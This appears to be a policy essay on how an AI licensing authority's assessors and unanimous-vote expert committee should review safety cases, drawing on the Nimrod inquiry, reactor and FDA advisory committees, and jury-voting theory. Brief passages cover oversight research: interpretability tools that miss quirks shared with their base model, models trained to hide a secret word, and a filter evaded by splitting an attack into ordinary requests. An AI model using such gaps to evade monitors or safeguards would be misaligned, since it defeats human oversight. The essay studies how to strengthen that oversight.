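Critics say that safety cases encourage confirmation bias. A developer trying to show that its system is safe will look for evidence that it is, and a reviewer who starts from the developer's argument may do the same. The best-known example is the safety case for the Nimrod, a British military aircraft. On 2 September 2006, a Nimrod caught fire in mid-air over Afghanistan, and all 14 people on board died. *The Nimrod Review*, the 2009 report of the official inquiry led by Charles Haddon-Cave, concluded that the safety case had been the best opportunity to prevent the accident.

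The defence company BAE Systems drew up the Nimrod safety case with a Ministry of Defence project team. The Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *The Nimrod Review* quotes an extract from the inquiry that calls the safety case "riddled with errors" and says it missed the key dangers. The people involved widely assumed that the Nimrod was safe anyway, because it had flown for 30 years. According to the summary in Parallel Project Training's *Haddon Cave Report Into The Loss Of RAF Nimrod Xv230*, BAE Systems left 40% of the hazards "Open" and another 30% "Unclassified". An assessor could have found these proportions by counting the entries in the full hazard list.

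In a later speech, Haddon-Cave (2017) said that the military system had led to a culture of "paper safety" at the expense of real safety. Its faults included long, obscurely worded documents, routine outsourcing, too little input from the people who operated the equipment, and audits that looked only at process. AI developers could easily repeat some of these. A company whose last three models caused no known disaster could assume that the next one is safe, much as 30 years of flying led people to assume that the Nimrod aircraft was safe. A language model can also produce a thousand pages of plausible documentation in an afternoon.

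Haddon-Cave recommended renaming safety cases "Risk Cases" to turn attention to what might go wrong. Feakins and colleagues report that the Ministry of Defence reviewed the idea and rejected it. They mention this when criticising a newer proposal, also discussed by Buhl and colleagues, that the regulator should receive a separate risk case in which a third party argues that the system is dangerous. Haddon-Cave's risk case would have replaced the safety case, while the newer kind would accompany it and have a different author, so the ministry's decision is weak evidence against the newer proposal. That proposal seems the better remedy for confirmation bias because it gives somebody a reason to look for faults.

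Another critic, Greenblatt, thinks safety cases harm people's reasoning and developers should concentrate on collecting evidence, according to Feakins and colleagues. They reply that a proper safety case does collect evidence about risk, throughout development. A licensing authority would need more than evidence, because otherwise its assessors would have to construct the developer's argument themselves and would then be checking their own work. They could still act on Greenblatt's objection by having one assessor study the test results and write a provisional conclusion before reading the developer's argument.

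Earlier contact between developer and regulator is another possible remedy. In industries such as nuclear power, regulators often comment on early drafts of a safety case, according to Buhl and colleagues. This makes the safety case less likely to be an afterthought. But an assessor who has spent a year suggesting improvements may be reluctant to conclude that the finished document is inadequate. If it had enough assessors, the authority could have one group advise on drafts and another carry out the final review.

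### Too few assessors, and too little access

AI expertise is concentrated in the companies that apply for licences, and Buhl and colleagues expect that a regulator may have to pay unusually high salaries to attract it. They suggest that a new review body could begin by advising on safety cases and take on the power to decide once it has experience. Written guidance on common errors, which other industries already use, would help less experienced assessors, though not much with errors that nobody has seen before.

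Computing costs are a smaller obstacle. Thesis9 gives a median cost of about $168 per successful attack by GPT-6.2 Astra on the simulated network. At that price, the 300 runs needed to show that a success rate is below 1% would cost about $50,000. But AISI spent five months designing, building and securing the network, and the Astra models solved it the first time AISI used it. An authority would need enough skilled people to keep building new tests while reviewing applications.

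Outside specialists can fill some of the gap by repeating a test or reviewing one part of a safety case, but using a separate organisation does not guarantee independent judgement. QinetiQ, a defence technology company, was the independent adviser on the Nimrod safety case, and the inquiry held that it shared responsibility for the failure. A private AI evaluator may also need developers' goodwill to get early access to their next models, which gives it a reason to avoid harsh conclusions.

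Public assessors also depend on developers for access. AISI could test the Astra models without their cyber safeguards only because it had access to them in that form. According to Thesis9, OpenAI told *The Guardian* that AISI had tested a pre-launch version of GPT-6.2 Astra and that the launched model had tighter safeguards. A licensing authority would have to check that the system it approved was the one the public received. It could record a digital fingerprint of the model's weights, which would change if the developer altered the weights. It would have to inspect filters and account rules separately, because they are not part of the weights.

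A licensing law could make access for assessors a condition of approval. The developer has to show that its system is safe enough, so if assessors could not examine something important, they would report any safety claim that depended on it as unsupported. This would give the developer a strong reason to cooperate. Assessors might still need the developer's engineers to run the model and explain its records, so the report should list what the assessors requested, what they received and which tests the developer's staff carried out.

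## The specialist committee: what a second group adds

By the time the assessors finish their report, they know more about the application than anyone outside the company that submitted it. The committee's members start later and have less time, so the reason for giving them the vote must be something other than better knowledge of the system.

### What the committee is for

The committee could check the assessors' reasoning. In the invented hacking case, the assessors sent the filter 1,000 requests in English and found that the developer's 99% claim held. A committee member could ask why they tested only English when people worldwide would use the service. Asking such questions takes some technical skill and enough time to find out how the assessors ran the test.

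Judging whether the remaining risk is acceptable is a different task. Committee members could agree with every sentence of the report on Application B and still disagree on this question. Engineers have no special authority on it, and the MPs who reported on British AI policy want the government to answer it. A law could follow their advice by setting the acceptable level of risk and leaving the committee to decide whether the application meets it.

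The committee also takes responsibility for the decision. If assessors had to sign the licence, they might tone down a finding that would hold up a popular product, or exaggerate a doubt to protect themselves. A separate signatory removes some of that pressure. But each group may start to rely on the other. Assessors may stop worrying about a weak passage because the committee will read it, and members may skim the passage because the assessors have already reviewed it.

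The members' responsibility depends on whether they advise or decide. An official can ignore an advisory committee's opinion, while a deciding committee's vote decides the outcome. In two-stage review, the committee decides when it is unanimous. If the vote is split, its members' reasons go to the board as advice.

The American committees on reactors and medicines, and the European Union's new panel on AI, only advise. Their history is useful evidence about how outside experts examine a regulator's work, but weaker evidence about how they would behave if their decisions were binding. An adviser who finds an applicant's evidence insufficient only has to say so, but a member with a binding vote has to refuse the licence, and may hesitate to do that when a company's main product is at stake.

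### Reactor safety in the United States

Congress wrote the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards into law in 1957. Staff at the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) evaluate the safety of a proposed reactor, the committee reviews the application and reports on it, and the Commission decides. The evaluation, including the committee's review, is typically the longest part of licensing a new plant, according to the Center on Global Energy Policy's *Improving the Efficiency of NRC Power Reactor Licensing*.

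Members hold meetings on an application as well as reading the staff's document. For an application to build a plant at Kemmerer, NRC minutes from late 2025 list a closed session with the staff and five days of subcommittee meetings, and show one member's name next to the application. The committee's own support staff also arrange exchanges with applicants, according to the NRC's *Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards*.

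In May 2025 President Trump signed an executive order, *Ordering the Reform of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission*, that reduced the safeguards committee's personnel and functions to the minimum the law requires. The committee was to focus its reviews on issues that are "truly novel or noteworthy". It began to comply in June. By late 2025 members were screening applications for novel features, and they postponed one discussion of accident analysis because it was not a high priority.

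The NRC turned the order into a regulation in November 2026. Until then, under the NRC's *Report of the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards*, every application to renew a reactor's licence went to the committee, and any report it wrote became public unless it was classified. According to *The NRC Just Cut Its Reactor Review Board Down to Statutory Minimums* (Gayed, 2026), the new rule ends those automatic referrals for 85 expected renewals, although the Commission could still ask for advice on an unusual one. The committee also loses its power to start its own general studies. The rule takes effect on 1 February 2027 unless the NRC receives significant adverse comments by 17 December (Bureaucracy Times, *Federal Register Watch*, 2026).

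Gayed, who writes for investors and welcomes the change, estimates that it would save 87.5 hours of review and $23,000 in travel per renewal. Ending the committee's three-yearly reviews of the NRC's safety research would save a further 73,100 hours, worth $16.1 million, or about $220 an hour. At that rate, a renewal review costs roughly $42,000 including travel, which is very little for permission to run a reactor for another 20 years. Delay is a more serious problem, since Gayed estimates that each extra round with the committee added months. The benefit of the committee's review is hard to estimate because nobody can count the accidents its questions prevented.

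The main argument for the cuts is that the second review repeats the first. The Office of Rep. Diana Harshbarger's *Support the Nuclear Advisory Committee Reform Act* points out that Congress set up the committee when nuclear energy was largely untested and the government had few experts of its own. The NRC now has plenty of them. A new AI authority would start much as the nuclear regulator did in 1957, with an unfamiliar technology and too few assessors. Harshbarger's reasoning therefore supports giving it a committee from the start and reconsidering the committee once the authority's staff have more experience.

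Harshbarger's bill has also changed in a way that matters for AI licensing. A June draft, the House Energy and Commerce Committee's *Nuclear Advisory Committee Reform Act* (2026), would have the safeguards committee review an application only if the Commission specifically asked. The bill caused the sharpest disagreement when a subcommittee considered six nuclear bills in July, according to the Office of Rep. Scott Peters' *House Subcommittee Advances Six Nuclear Bills to Streamline NRC Licensing*.

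An amended version, which the full House committee approved unanimously in September, instead lets the safeguards committee decline to review an application that raises nothing unique, novel or noteworthy. *Nuclear Regulatory Reform Beyond the Permitting Bill* (Finan, 2026) notes that Representative Pallone made the amendment a condition of supporting the package. Either version could spare the experts routine work, but under the June draft, a Commission that expected an awkward opinion could avoid it by not asking for a review.

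The executive order left the committee's duties under the Atomic Energy Act in place, above all the review of new reactors. The duties the NRC is now removing existed only in its own regulations. If legislators want an AI committee's vote to survive a change of administration, they should put it in the statute, so that removing it would take another act of Congress or Parliament.

### Medicines and the aducanumab decision

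The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) sends some drug applications to committees of outside experts, who discuss the evidence in public and often vote. The agency's leaders then decide, and the vote does not bind them.

The FDA usually follows its advisory committees' votes. *Association of Advisory Committee Votes With US Food and Drug Administration Decision-Making* (2023), by C. Joseph Daval's group at Harvard, covers 409 meetings on human drugs between 2010 and 2021. Overall, 88% of the FDA's actions agreed with the committee's vote, according to a summary by Wonder (2023). For new drugs, the figure was 86% a year after the vote, AJMC (2024) reported. When a committee voted against a drug, the agency refused it 67% of the time.

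High agreement doesn't prove that the committees had much influence. FDA staff and committee members study the same trials, so they would often reach the same conclusion even if the agency ignored the advice. To measure influence, a researcher would need to know which way the staff leaned before each meeting and how often they changed their minds afterwards. Negative votes are more revealing, because the agency overrode about a third of them.

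The best-known case is aducanumab, an Alzheimer's drug that Biogen sold as Aduhelm. The FDA approved it in June 2021, although ten of the committee's eleven members had voted against it, according to the Coalition for Healthcare Communication's *Only 6 Percent of Novel Drug Approvals in 2021 Involved Advisory Committee*. Several members resigned in protest. One of them, Aaron Kesselheim of Harvard Medical School, said it might be the FDA's worst approval decision in memory.

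The vote could not stop the approval, but it let anyone see that the agency had overruled its own advisers. Kesselheim and colleagues later studied how often that happened. Under the unanimity rule, a committee that voted ten to one against aducanumab would not have refused it either. The application would have gone to a higher board, along with the ten members' reasons for rejecting the drug. The board could still have approved the drug, but would have had to give its own reasons.

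The FDA also largely controls whether a committee sees a drug. The division reviewing the drug usually makes that choice, according to Relias Media's *More Transparency Might Bolster Trust in FDA Advisory Committees*, so reviewers usually decide whether a committee examines their own work. The Federation of American Scientists' *The Future of Voting for FDA Advisory Committees* reports that the agency referred 55% of the drugs it approved to a committee in 2010, but only 6% in 2021. Committee meetings of all kinds fell from 50 in 2012 to 18 in 2021, according to Brennan's *No more FDA adcomm votes?* (2023).

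The 88% figure therefore covers only the questions that the FDA chose to put to a vote. Under two-stage review, assessors do not have this choice, because every application on the full route goes to the committee. The licensing officer who sorts the applications has some of that discretion instead.

### The European Union's scientific panel

The EU's AI Act does not require developers of general-purpose models to apply for a licence. The AI Office, part of the European Commission, enforces the Act's rules on these models, and a scientific panel advises it on matters such as how to test them and which ones pose systemic risks. The Commission appointed the panel on 1 June 2026, according to *The Scientific Panel of Independent Experts* on artificialintelligenceact.eu.

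The panel has 60 seats. In its call for applicants, the European Commission (2025) asked for people with up-to-date scientific or technical knowledge of AI or its effects, who would serve as individuals, not as representatives of an organisation. At least four-fifths of the members, or 48, must be nationals of EU countries or certain associated countries.

The panel's members can send the AI Office a formal warning, called a qualified alert, about a systemic risk. They can do this without being asked, whereas the FDA's committees act only when invited and the reactor committee is about to lose its power to start studies. An alert does not restrict the model. The AI Office receives the panel's reasons and decides what to do.

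The European Commission's *Procedure to issue qualified alerts* (2025) requires at least a simple majority of the panel's members to support an alert. With all 60 seats filled, that means 31 votes. Because the majority is of members rather than votes cast, an absence has the same effect as a no vote. If only 40 experts took part, 31 votes would be 78% of those present.

This is a high bar for a warning. The AI Office can investigate a mistaken alert and drop it, which does far less harm than overlooking a real danger. Yet 25 experts who saw such a danger could not issue an alert if the others disagreed or stayed away. Two-stage review involves the board if even one of the five members has doubts.

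### Choosing the members

A panel of 60 can cover many fields but is too large to go through a safety case together. Harshbarger's bill, as introduced, would allow the reactor committee up to 15 members, according to PolicySoup's *Nuclear Advisory Committee Reform Act*. A committee of five can question an assessor properly in an afternoon but will lack some kinds of expertise. Each extra member fills a gap but can also split the vote, so under a unanimity rule a large committee would send more applications to the board.

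An authority could keep a large pool of experts and choose five for each application. For Application B it might want two specialists in biological weapons, and for the hacking case somebody who has defended a company network. If a developer resubmitted a refused application, the same five should consider it, which would avoid the problem Mowshowitz found in the 2024 model act.

Members are most useful when they know things the assessors don't. The hacking safety case failed because one person could open many accounts. Someone who had investigated bank fraud would probably have asked about that at once, while another machine-learning researcher might have spent the time examining the filter. To keep a mixed committee focused on a single question, the authority could require each member to state in writing whether the evidence justifies the stated use at the level of risk the law allows.

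Appointments can undermine independence even if each member is well qualified. If the head of the authority hires the assessors and also picks the committee, members who expose the assessors' mistakes may embarrass the person who decides whether to reappoint them. EU panel members serve two-year renewable terms, according to Agence Europe's *European Commission formalises creation of panel of experts to strengthen AI Office*, so they depend on the Commission for a second term. A single term of five or six years would avoid this, though the committee would lose people just as they became good at the work.

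The EU bars panel members from working for a model provider, or having a contract with one, during their term, and publishes their declarations of interest. The bar doesn't cover an expert who left a developer just before the term or hopes to join one just after it. The three-year exclusion in the 2024 model act would keep out those who had recently left. A less drastic rule would let former employees serve but replace them with a substitute when their old employer applies for a licence.

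The unanimity rule changes which conflicts of interest matter most. Under majority voting, a member of a five-person committee who owns shares in the applicant's rival needs two allies to block a licence. Under a unanimity rule, that member can single-handedly send the application to the board and delay the applicant's launch by weeks. A member who favours the applicant can't secure a licence alone but can prevent a final refusal. Conflict rules therefore have to cover interests in competitors as well as in the applicant. Requiring members to publish their reasons would also make a pretext easier to spot.

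### When a second look is not independent

The usual argument for a second group is that it may catch a flaw the first group missed. It can do this only if it has some way of finding the flaw. If the assessors had missed the flaw in Application C, a committee member who read the safety case might still have noticed it, but five members who read only the assessors' report would have missed it too.

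Recruiting from the same few employers can have a similar effect even when everyone reads the whole file. If the assessors and the committee all learned to test models at the same two or three AI companies, they may trust the same tests and overlook the same hazards. Declarations of interest won't reveal this, because someone with no shares, no contract and no wish to help a former employer can still think the way people there do. Recruiting university researchers only partly solves the problem, since some rely on developers for funding or access to models.

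A defender of the committee could reply that it is useful even if it never finds a new flaw. Assessors who expect hard questions will probably write a more careful report, and somebody has to judge whether the risk is acceptable, which testing cannot settle. Outside experts can also make a decision more credible. Daval made this argument about the FDA in Craven (2022), *FDA's use of adcomms prior to drug approval decreased*.

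The first two points are good reasons to have a committee, but they aren't evidence that it will catch errors. The credibility a committee adds can also do harm, because if the members have checked nothing, their approval gives the public more confidence than the evidence justifies. The Nimrod safety case, for example, had an independent adviser and still contained serious errors.

Access to the evidence is the most important safeguard. Along with the report, members should receive the safety case, the logs, the discarded test runs and any written disagreement among the assessors. In a September letter about the NRC's reforms, the Senate Appropriations Committee (2026) had to ask the agency for its staff's formal objections. An AI committee should get such objections automatically, before it votes.

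Nobody can read thousands of pages of logs closely, so the members would have to divide the work. Each could choose one claim and trace it back to the original results. One member could read the safety case and write down any concerns before opening the assessors' report. If a single member leads on each application, the rest may come to depend on that person as they would have on the assessors. Two leads with different backgrounds would reduce this risk.

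Members also need a way to order new tests. In the hacking case, the assessors had no time to test an attack split into ordinary questions. A committee with a small budget could order that test. Without a budget, its members could only guess how serious the hazard was or refuse the licence because of it.

The authority could reserve at least two of the committee's five seats for people who have never worked for an AI developer or taken money from one. Candidates could come from aviation safety, fraud investigation or infectious disease control, where people are used to asking how a reassuring document might be wrong. They would need help with the technical material, and that help should not come only from the assessors.

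An authority could also measure whether its committee finds flaws that the assessors missed, by recording each one that a member raised and the report had not mentioned. A low count might only mean that the assessors were good, so the authority could run practice cases too, giving members an old application and a copy of its report with a known flaw left out. If the members missed most of the omitted flaws, the authority would know that their votes added little to the assessors' work.

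## What a unanimous vote shows

Once the committee approves an application unanimously, nobody else examines it before the developer gets its licence. The value of the unanimity rule therefore depends on how often all the members would approve a system whose safety case has a serious flaw. This almost never happens if members err independently, but it can happen often if they tend to make the same mistakes, and enlarging the committee then does little to prevent it.

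### If members err independently

Let n be the number of committee members, p the probability that a member notices a serious flaw and votes to refuse, and f the probability that a member objects to a sound application. Members' errors are independent if learning that one member missed a flaw makes it no more likely that another missed it too.

A flawed system wins unanimous approval only if all n members miss the flaw. Each member misses it with probability 1 − p, independently of the others, so the chance of a false approval is (1 − p)<sup>n</sup>. A sound application wins unanimous approval only if nobody objects. Each member wrongly objects with probability f, so the application is approved unanimously with probability (1 − f)<sup>n</sup> and draws at least one objection with probability 1 − (1 − f)<sup>n</sup>.

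With invented figures of p = 0.7 and f = 0.1, a committee of five would approve 0.24% of flawed systems and fail to approve 41% of sound ones. A committee of three would approve 2.7% of flawed systems and fail to approve 27% of sound ones. The two extra members make false approvals eleven times rarer but increase needless escalations (sound applications that go to the board) by half. A committee of five would unanimously refuse only one in 100,000 sound applications.

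Someone deciding whether to trust a licensed system needs to know the chance that it is flawed given that the committee approved it. This depends on the share of applications that are flawed. If 100 out of 1,000 are flawed, the committee of five would unanimously approve, on average, about 531 of the 900 sound systems and 0.24 of the flawed ones. A unanimously approved system would then have about a 0.05% chance of being flawed, compared with 10% before the vote.

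### If members share a blind spot

Multiplying the probabilities is valid only if the errors are independent. Members who rely on the same technical assessment, as the committee might have done with Application C, can all miss a flaw that the assessors did not report.

Let c be the probability that a flawed application has a flaw of this kind, a shared blind spot. Assume that every member votes to approve when it does, and that members otherwise err independently, as before. The probability of a false approval becomes c + (1 − c)(1 − p)<sup>n</sup>. With c = 0.1, the committee of five approves 10.2% of flawed applications instead of 0.24%. The chance that a unanimously approved application is flawed rises from about 0.05% to about 1.9%. If half of all applications were flawed, this chance would be 15%.

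Adding members reduces only the second term of the formula. Going from three members to five lowers the false-approval rate from 12.4% to 10.2%, but no committee, however large, can get it below 10%. Each new member also adds another chance of a needless objection. With seven members, more than half of sound applications would fail to win unanimous approval.

Unanimous approval by a very large committee could even count against a system. With 23 members, someone would object to almost every sound application, so only 9% of sound systems would win unanimous approval, compared with 10% of flawed ones. A system that all 23 members approved would have an 11% chance of being flawed, slightly higher than before the vote.

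*Too good to be true* (Gunn, Chapeau-Blondeau and colleagues, 2016) found the same effect in police line-ups. It used rates from earlier experiments, in which a witness picks out a guilty suspect 52% of the time and an innocent one 13% of the time, and assumed that one line-up in a hundred is biased, so that each witness picks the suspect 90% of the time regardless of guilt. If guilt and innocence are equally likely at the start, the first few matching identifications make guilt more likely, but further ones make it less likely because a biased line-up becomes the better explanation for the agreement. The probability of guilt never reaches 95%, however many witnesses agree.

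Unanimous agreement among 23 witnesses is barely more reliable than a coin toss. Gunn and colleagues chose that number because the Sanhedrin, the high court of ancient Judea, tried ordinary capital cases with 23 judges and acquitted a defendant if all of them voted to condemn. According to the Talmud, this was because the court had to delay sentencing until the next day in the hope of finding new points for the defence. In two-stage review, by contrast, complete agreement ends the inquiry.

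In the line-up model, bias makes agreement more likely than guilt does. An unusually persuasive report might affect a committee the same way, by quieting every kind of doubt. But if the report merely omits a flaw, members may still object for mistaken reasons as often as they do with sound applications. A unanimously approved system then has about a 1.1% chance of being flawed, whether the committee has five members or 23, so enlarging the committee would make unanimity neither weaker nor stronger evidence.

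Members' errors can coincide even without a complete shared blind spot, because some flaws are harder to see than others. If each member catches 90% of the easier half of flaws and 50% of the harder half, the average is still 70%, but a committee of five would unanimously approve 1.6% of flawed systems, over six times the earlier figure. Almost all of those false approvals would involve the harder flaws. An authority that knew only its members' average detection rate would underestimate how often the committee unanimously approves flawed systems.

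Assessors' tools can miss things too. An activation oracle is a language model trained to answer questions about what is going on inside another model. According to MINT Research's *Alignment and Control* (2026), Raffaello Fornasiere and colleagues built oracles on two models with artificial fixations, one with Italian food and the other with military submarines. Each oracle tended to miss the fixation it shared with its base model but caught the other one. The pattern recurred in 20 models trained to keep a secret word. Because the researchers planted these quirks, the experiment doesn't show how common such failures are in practice. It does suggest that assessors who examine a model with a tool built from that model should repeat the examination with a tool built from a different one.

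A shared mistake can also produce a unanimous refusal. Suppose that for 1% of sound applications, an error in the assessors' tests convinces every member that the system is dangerous. With the other figures unchanged, including the 10% blind spot, the committee would unanimously refuse about 15 of the 100 flawed systems and 9 of the 900 sound ones. More than a third of its unanimous refusals would be wrong. The proportion is high because members seldom all notice a real flaw, so a few shared false alarms make up much of the total.

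### Majority voting and Condorcet's theorem

Under majority voting, a flawed system gets a licence if at least three of the five members miss the flaw. If errors are independent and p and f are unchanged, this happens with 16% of flawed systems, and the majority would refuse fewer than 1% of sound applications. The table compares the rules, assuming that one application in ten is flawed.

| Committee and rule | Flawed systems approved, no blind spot | Flawed systems approved, 10% blind spot | Sound systems not approved | Approved systems that are flawed, no blind spot | Approved systems that are flawed, 10% blind spot |
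|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One member | 30% | 37% | 10% | 3.6% | 4.4% |
| Three, unanimous | 2.7% | 12.4% | 27% | 0.4% | 1.9% |
| Five, unanimous | 0.24% | 10.2% | 41% | 0.05% | 1.9% |
| Seven, unanimous | 0.02% | 10.0% | 52% | 0.005% | 2.3% |
| Five, majority | 16% | 25% | 0.9% | 1.8% | 2.7% |

The unanimity rule reduces the share of approved systems that are flawed from 1.8% to 0.05% when there is no blind spot, which could easily justify a lot of extra work for the board. With a 10% blind spot, the share falls only from 2.7% to 1.9%, yet the board still receives about 44% of all applications. The case for unanimity over a simple majority therefore depends heavily on how independent the members' errors are.

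The best-known mathematical argument for deciding by vote has the same weakness. In 1785 the French mathematician and philosopher Condorcet considered a group choosing between two options, one of them correct. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* sets out his theorem, which assumes that members are right or wrong independently of one another and that each has the same chance, greater than one half, of being right. Under these assumptions, the chance that the majority is right grows with each pair of members added to an odd-sized group, and approaches certainty. If each member catches 70% of flaws, a majority of three catches 78%, of five 84% and of eleven 92%.

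A secret ballot stops one member's vote from influencing another's, but it doesn't make votes independent in the required sense, because anything that affects several members at once can still make them err together. The encyclopedia gives shared evidence, shared methods and a hot or noisy room as examples. Dietrich and Spiekermann (2012) describe the independence assumption as "notoriously violated".

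For a given report, members' remaining errors might well be independent, as the theorem requires. But the theorem also requires each member to be more likely right than wrong. If the report is misleading, each member who relies on it is more likely to be wrong, and adding such members makes a wrong majority more likely.

Dietrich and Spiekermann proved a version of the theorem that allows for this. Larger groups still do better than smaller ones if members are more often competent than not, but they remain fallible. As a group grows, its chance of being right approaches the probability that the shared evidence points towards the truth, plus half the probability that it points neither way. If the evidence is misleading for one flawed application in ten and helpful for the rest, even a very large committee voting by majority will miss a tenth of the flaws. The blind spot puts the same 10% limit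 on the unanimity rule.

None of these theorems concerns unanimity, which is better at catching flaws that only one member is likely to notice. Suppose a flaw lies in one member's field, and that member has a 90% chance of noticing it while the other four have only a 20% chance each. If they err independently, a majority vote would license the system 83% of the time, because the specialist would usually be outvoted. Under the unanimity rule, only 4% of such systems would get through, since one objection sends the application to the board. A committee of people with different backgrounds therefore gains more from unanimity than a committee of similar people does.

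The same power makes the rule vulnerable to one overly cautious member. If that member objected to half of all sound applications and each of the other four objected to a tenth, 67% of sound applications would fail to win unanimous approval. A majority vote would mostly offset that member's excess objections.

Discussion also makes a unanimous vote harder to interpret. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, members who share their sources each get more varied information, but their judgements also become more alike. If the fraud investigator on a committee explains how easily one person can open 40 accounts, the others may all see the flaw, and a four-to-one vote may become a unanimous refusal. Discussion can also persuade a member with a correct objection to approve, and members may simply defer to their colleagues. The formulas don't account for such deference because they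 assume that everyone votes honestly on their own judgement.

### How far AI safety researchers agree

No published study appears to have measured p, f or c for people reviewing AI safety cases. The nearest evidence concerns research proposals. In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) recruited ten AI safety researchers with six months to four years of experience to score 135 proposals written by an AI model from 1 to 5. Four researchers scored each proposal alone, then discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. Baig and colleagues measured how often one researcher's preference between two proposals matched the preferences of the pair who had taken no part in that researcher's discussion.

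Before the discussions, the researchers agreed 53% of the time, when chance would have given 50%. Discussion alone didn't raise overall agreement, which was 49% afterwards. Agreement rose only among judgements in which the researcher reported strong confidence, from 59% to 68%, and these made up fewer than a fifth of the comparisons. Baig and colleagues kept only confident judgements with a gap of at least two points between the scores. This left 92 pairs of proposals, on which they estimate that researchers agree 77% of the time. Another researcher had scored both proposals in 50 of those pairs, which allows a more direct comparison, and agreement there was 83%.

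If committee members agreed as little as the researchers did at first, almost every application would go to the board. Five people voting by coin toss are unanimous only once in 16 votes. But committee members would have far more time than the researchers, who had 90 minutes alone and an hour of discussion for every 15 proposals, or about ten minutes per proposal, as a reader pointed out in the online discussion of *TASTE*. Committee members would also answer a narrower question, whether the evidence justifies a stated use, and have a technical report to help them.

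The reasons for the disagreements are more informative for a licensing authority than the percentages. In 17% of cases one researcher had misread the proposal, and in 9% one didn't know about relevant earlier work. Discussion can correct both. Another 23% came from different expectations about, for example, how well a technique would work in new settings, which is similar to the disagreement over Application B. More tests could settle some of these. In 21% the researchers weighed a proposal's importance, novelty and practicality differently. A law that fixes the question and the acceptable level of risk would remove some of these disagreements.

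Baig and colleagues built the 92 pairs to test AI models, which a committee might consider using as inexpensive extra reviewers. The best model, Anthropic's Fable 5, matched the researchers' preferences 60% of the time, and most others did little better than chance. Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol scored near chance, although both were among the leading models on general tests of how well AI systems carry out tasks. These results are a reason not to give such models a vote based on their other abilities. They don't show how well the models would find a specific flaw in a safety case, a task that has a correct answer.

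The same limitation applies to the human figures. Nobody knows which proposals were better, so the study measures agreement, not accuracy. Even a perfect measurement of agreement on flawed safety cases would leave p and c unknown. Two independent reviewers agree about a flawed system if both notice the flaw or both miss it, which has probability p² + (1 − p)². If they agree 68% of the time, as confident researchers did after discussion, each could be catching 80% of flaws or only 20%. Reviewers who share a blind spot covering 24% of flawed systems, and who each catch 70% of the rest, would also agree 68% of the time. A committee of five would unanimously approve 0.03% of flawed systems in the first case, 33% in the second and 24% in the third.

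To tell these cases apart, an authority needs applications with known flaws and a record of each member's vote before any discussion. It could use the practice cases in which the report omits a flaw. Suppose it gave a committee 40 of them. If p were 0.7 and errors were independent, the chance that the members unanimously approved at least one would be only 9%. With a 10% blind spot, they would unanimously approve about four, and the chance of at least one would be 99%. A few dozen cases could therefore reveal a blind spot of that size.

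The people who prepare such files can plant only flaws they already know about, so the exercise will probably underestimate c. The authority could also have assessors review old approvals. Whenever researchers discover a new way to defeat a safeguard or draw out a hidden ability, assessors could count how many of the safety cases the committee had approved unanimously depended on the assumption that had just failed.

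## How a unanimity rule changes the way members vote

The error rates for unanimous votes are calculated on the assumption that each member votes on their own judgement. But a member who considers when their vote would change the outcome may have a good reason to approve an application they would refuse if deciding alone. Members may also give way because they dislike being the only one to refuse or expect escalation to cause trouble.

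### Why a doubtful member might approve

In a hypothetical committee with a simpler rule than the one in two-stage review, five members vote at the same time, and the authority refuses the licence unless all five approve. In this example, half of all applications have a seriously flawed safety case. Each member forms a private impression of the file that is right 70% of the time, and wants the committee to approve any system that is more likely to be sound than flawed.

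One member has an unfavourable impression of the application. If she were deciding alone, she would put the chance of a flaw at 70% and refuse. In the committee, her vote changes the outcome only if the other four all approve, because otherwise the application fails whatever she does. She can therefore ask what she would believe if they had all approved.

If her colleagues vote honestly, four approvals mean four favourable impressions, each 7/3 times as likely with a sound application as with a flawed one. Her own doubt cancels one of them. The remaining three give odds of (7/3)<sup>3</sup>, or about 12.7 to one, that the application is sound. This is a 93% chance, so she should approve despite her doubt.

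But every other doubtful member can reason the same way, and if they all approved regardless, their votes would give her no information. A Nash equilibrium is a set of strategies in which nobody can do better by changing only their own. In the equilibrium here, members with favourable impressions always approve and doubtful members approve 58% of the time. At that rate, four approvals are just enough evidence to balance one member's doubt.

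*Convicting the Innocent* (Timothy Feddersen and Wolfgang Pesendorfer, 1998) models how a unanimity rule affects jurors' votes. The jurors share the same aims, vote simultaneously without talking, and acquit unless all of them vote to convict. Each receives a signal that points towards guilt or innocence with a fixed reliability, and the signals are independent given whether the defendant is guilty. Under these assumptions, a unanimity rule can lead to more wrongful convictions than a majority rule. As the jury grows, the probabilities of convicting an innocent defendant and acquitting a guilty one both fall to zero under majority rule, but neither does under unanimity.

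The five-member example gives the same result, with a flawed application in place of an innocent defendant.

| Rule and behaviour | Flawed applications approved | Sound applications refused |
|---|---|---|
| Unanimity, honest votes | 0.24% | 83% |
| Unanimity, strategic votes | 18% | 49% |
| Majority, honest votes | 16% | 16% |

Honest voting is an equilibrium under the majority rule here because a member's vote matters only when the others split two to two, and those votes cancel out. With eleven members, strategic voting under unanimity would approve 21% of flawed applications, compared with 8% under majority voting.

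Strategic voting doesn't always make unanimity worse than majority voting. Suppose instead that members notice 70% of flaws and object to 10% of sound applications, that one application in ten is flawed, and that members want to be 90% sure an application is sound before approving it. Strategic voting would then raise the share of flawed applications approved from 0.24% to 6.4%, well below the 16% under honest majority voting. The share of sound applications that fail would drop from 41% to 27%.

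The model also limits how much any one person can discover. A member who opened 40 accounts in an afternoon would have far stronger evidence than a 70% impression. Four honest approvals favour soundness by about 30 to one, so she should still refuse if her discovery is more than 30 times as likely with a flawed safety case as with a sound one. Di Tillio, Ottaviani and Sørensen (2026) prove more generally, in *Information Comparison of Order Statistics, with Applications to Auctions and Voting*, that very large juries that need unanimity to convict can be reliably right only if jurors sometimes receive arbitrarily strong evidence of innocence. A licensing committee that can order its own tests is therefore less exposed to the problem than one whose members only form impressions of a report.

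### Whether escalation works like a mistrial

*In Defense of Unanimous Jury Verdicts* (Coughlan, 2000) adds two features of real juries to the 1998 model. Jurors talk to each other, and a split jury produces a mistrial, after which the prosecution can retry the defendant. Coughlan showed that with either change, honest voting is an equilibrium under fairly general conditions. Unanimity then produces fewer errors than any other voting rule.

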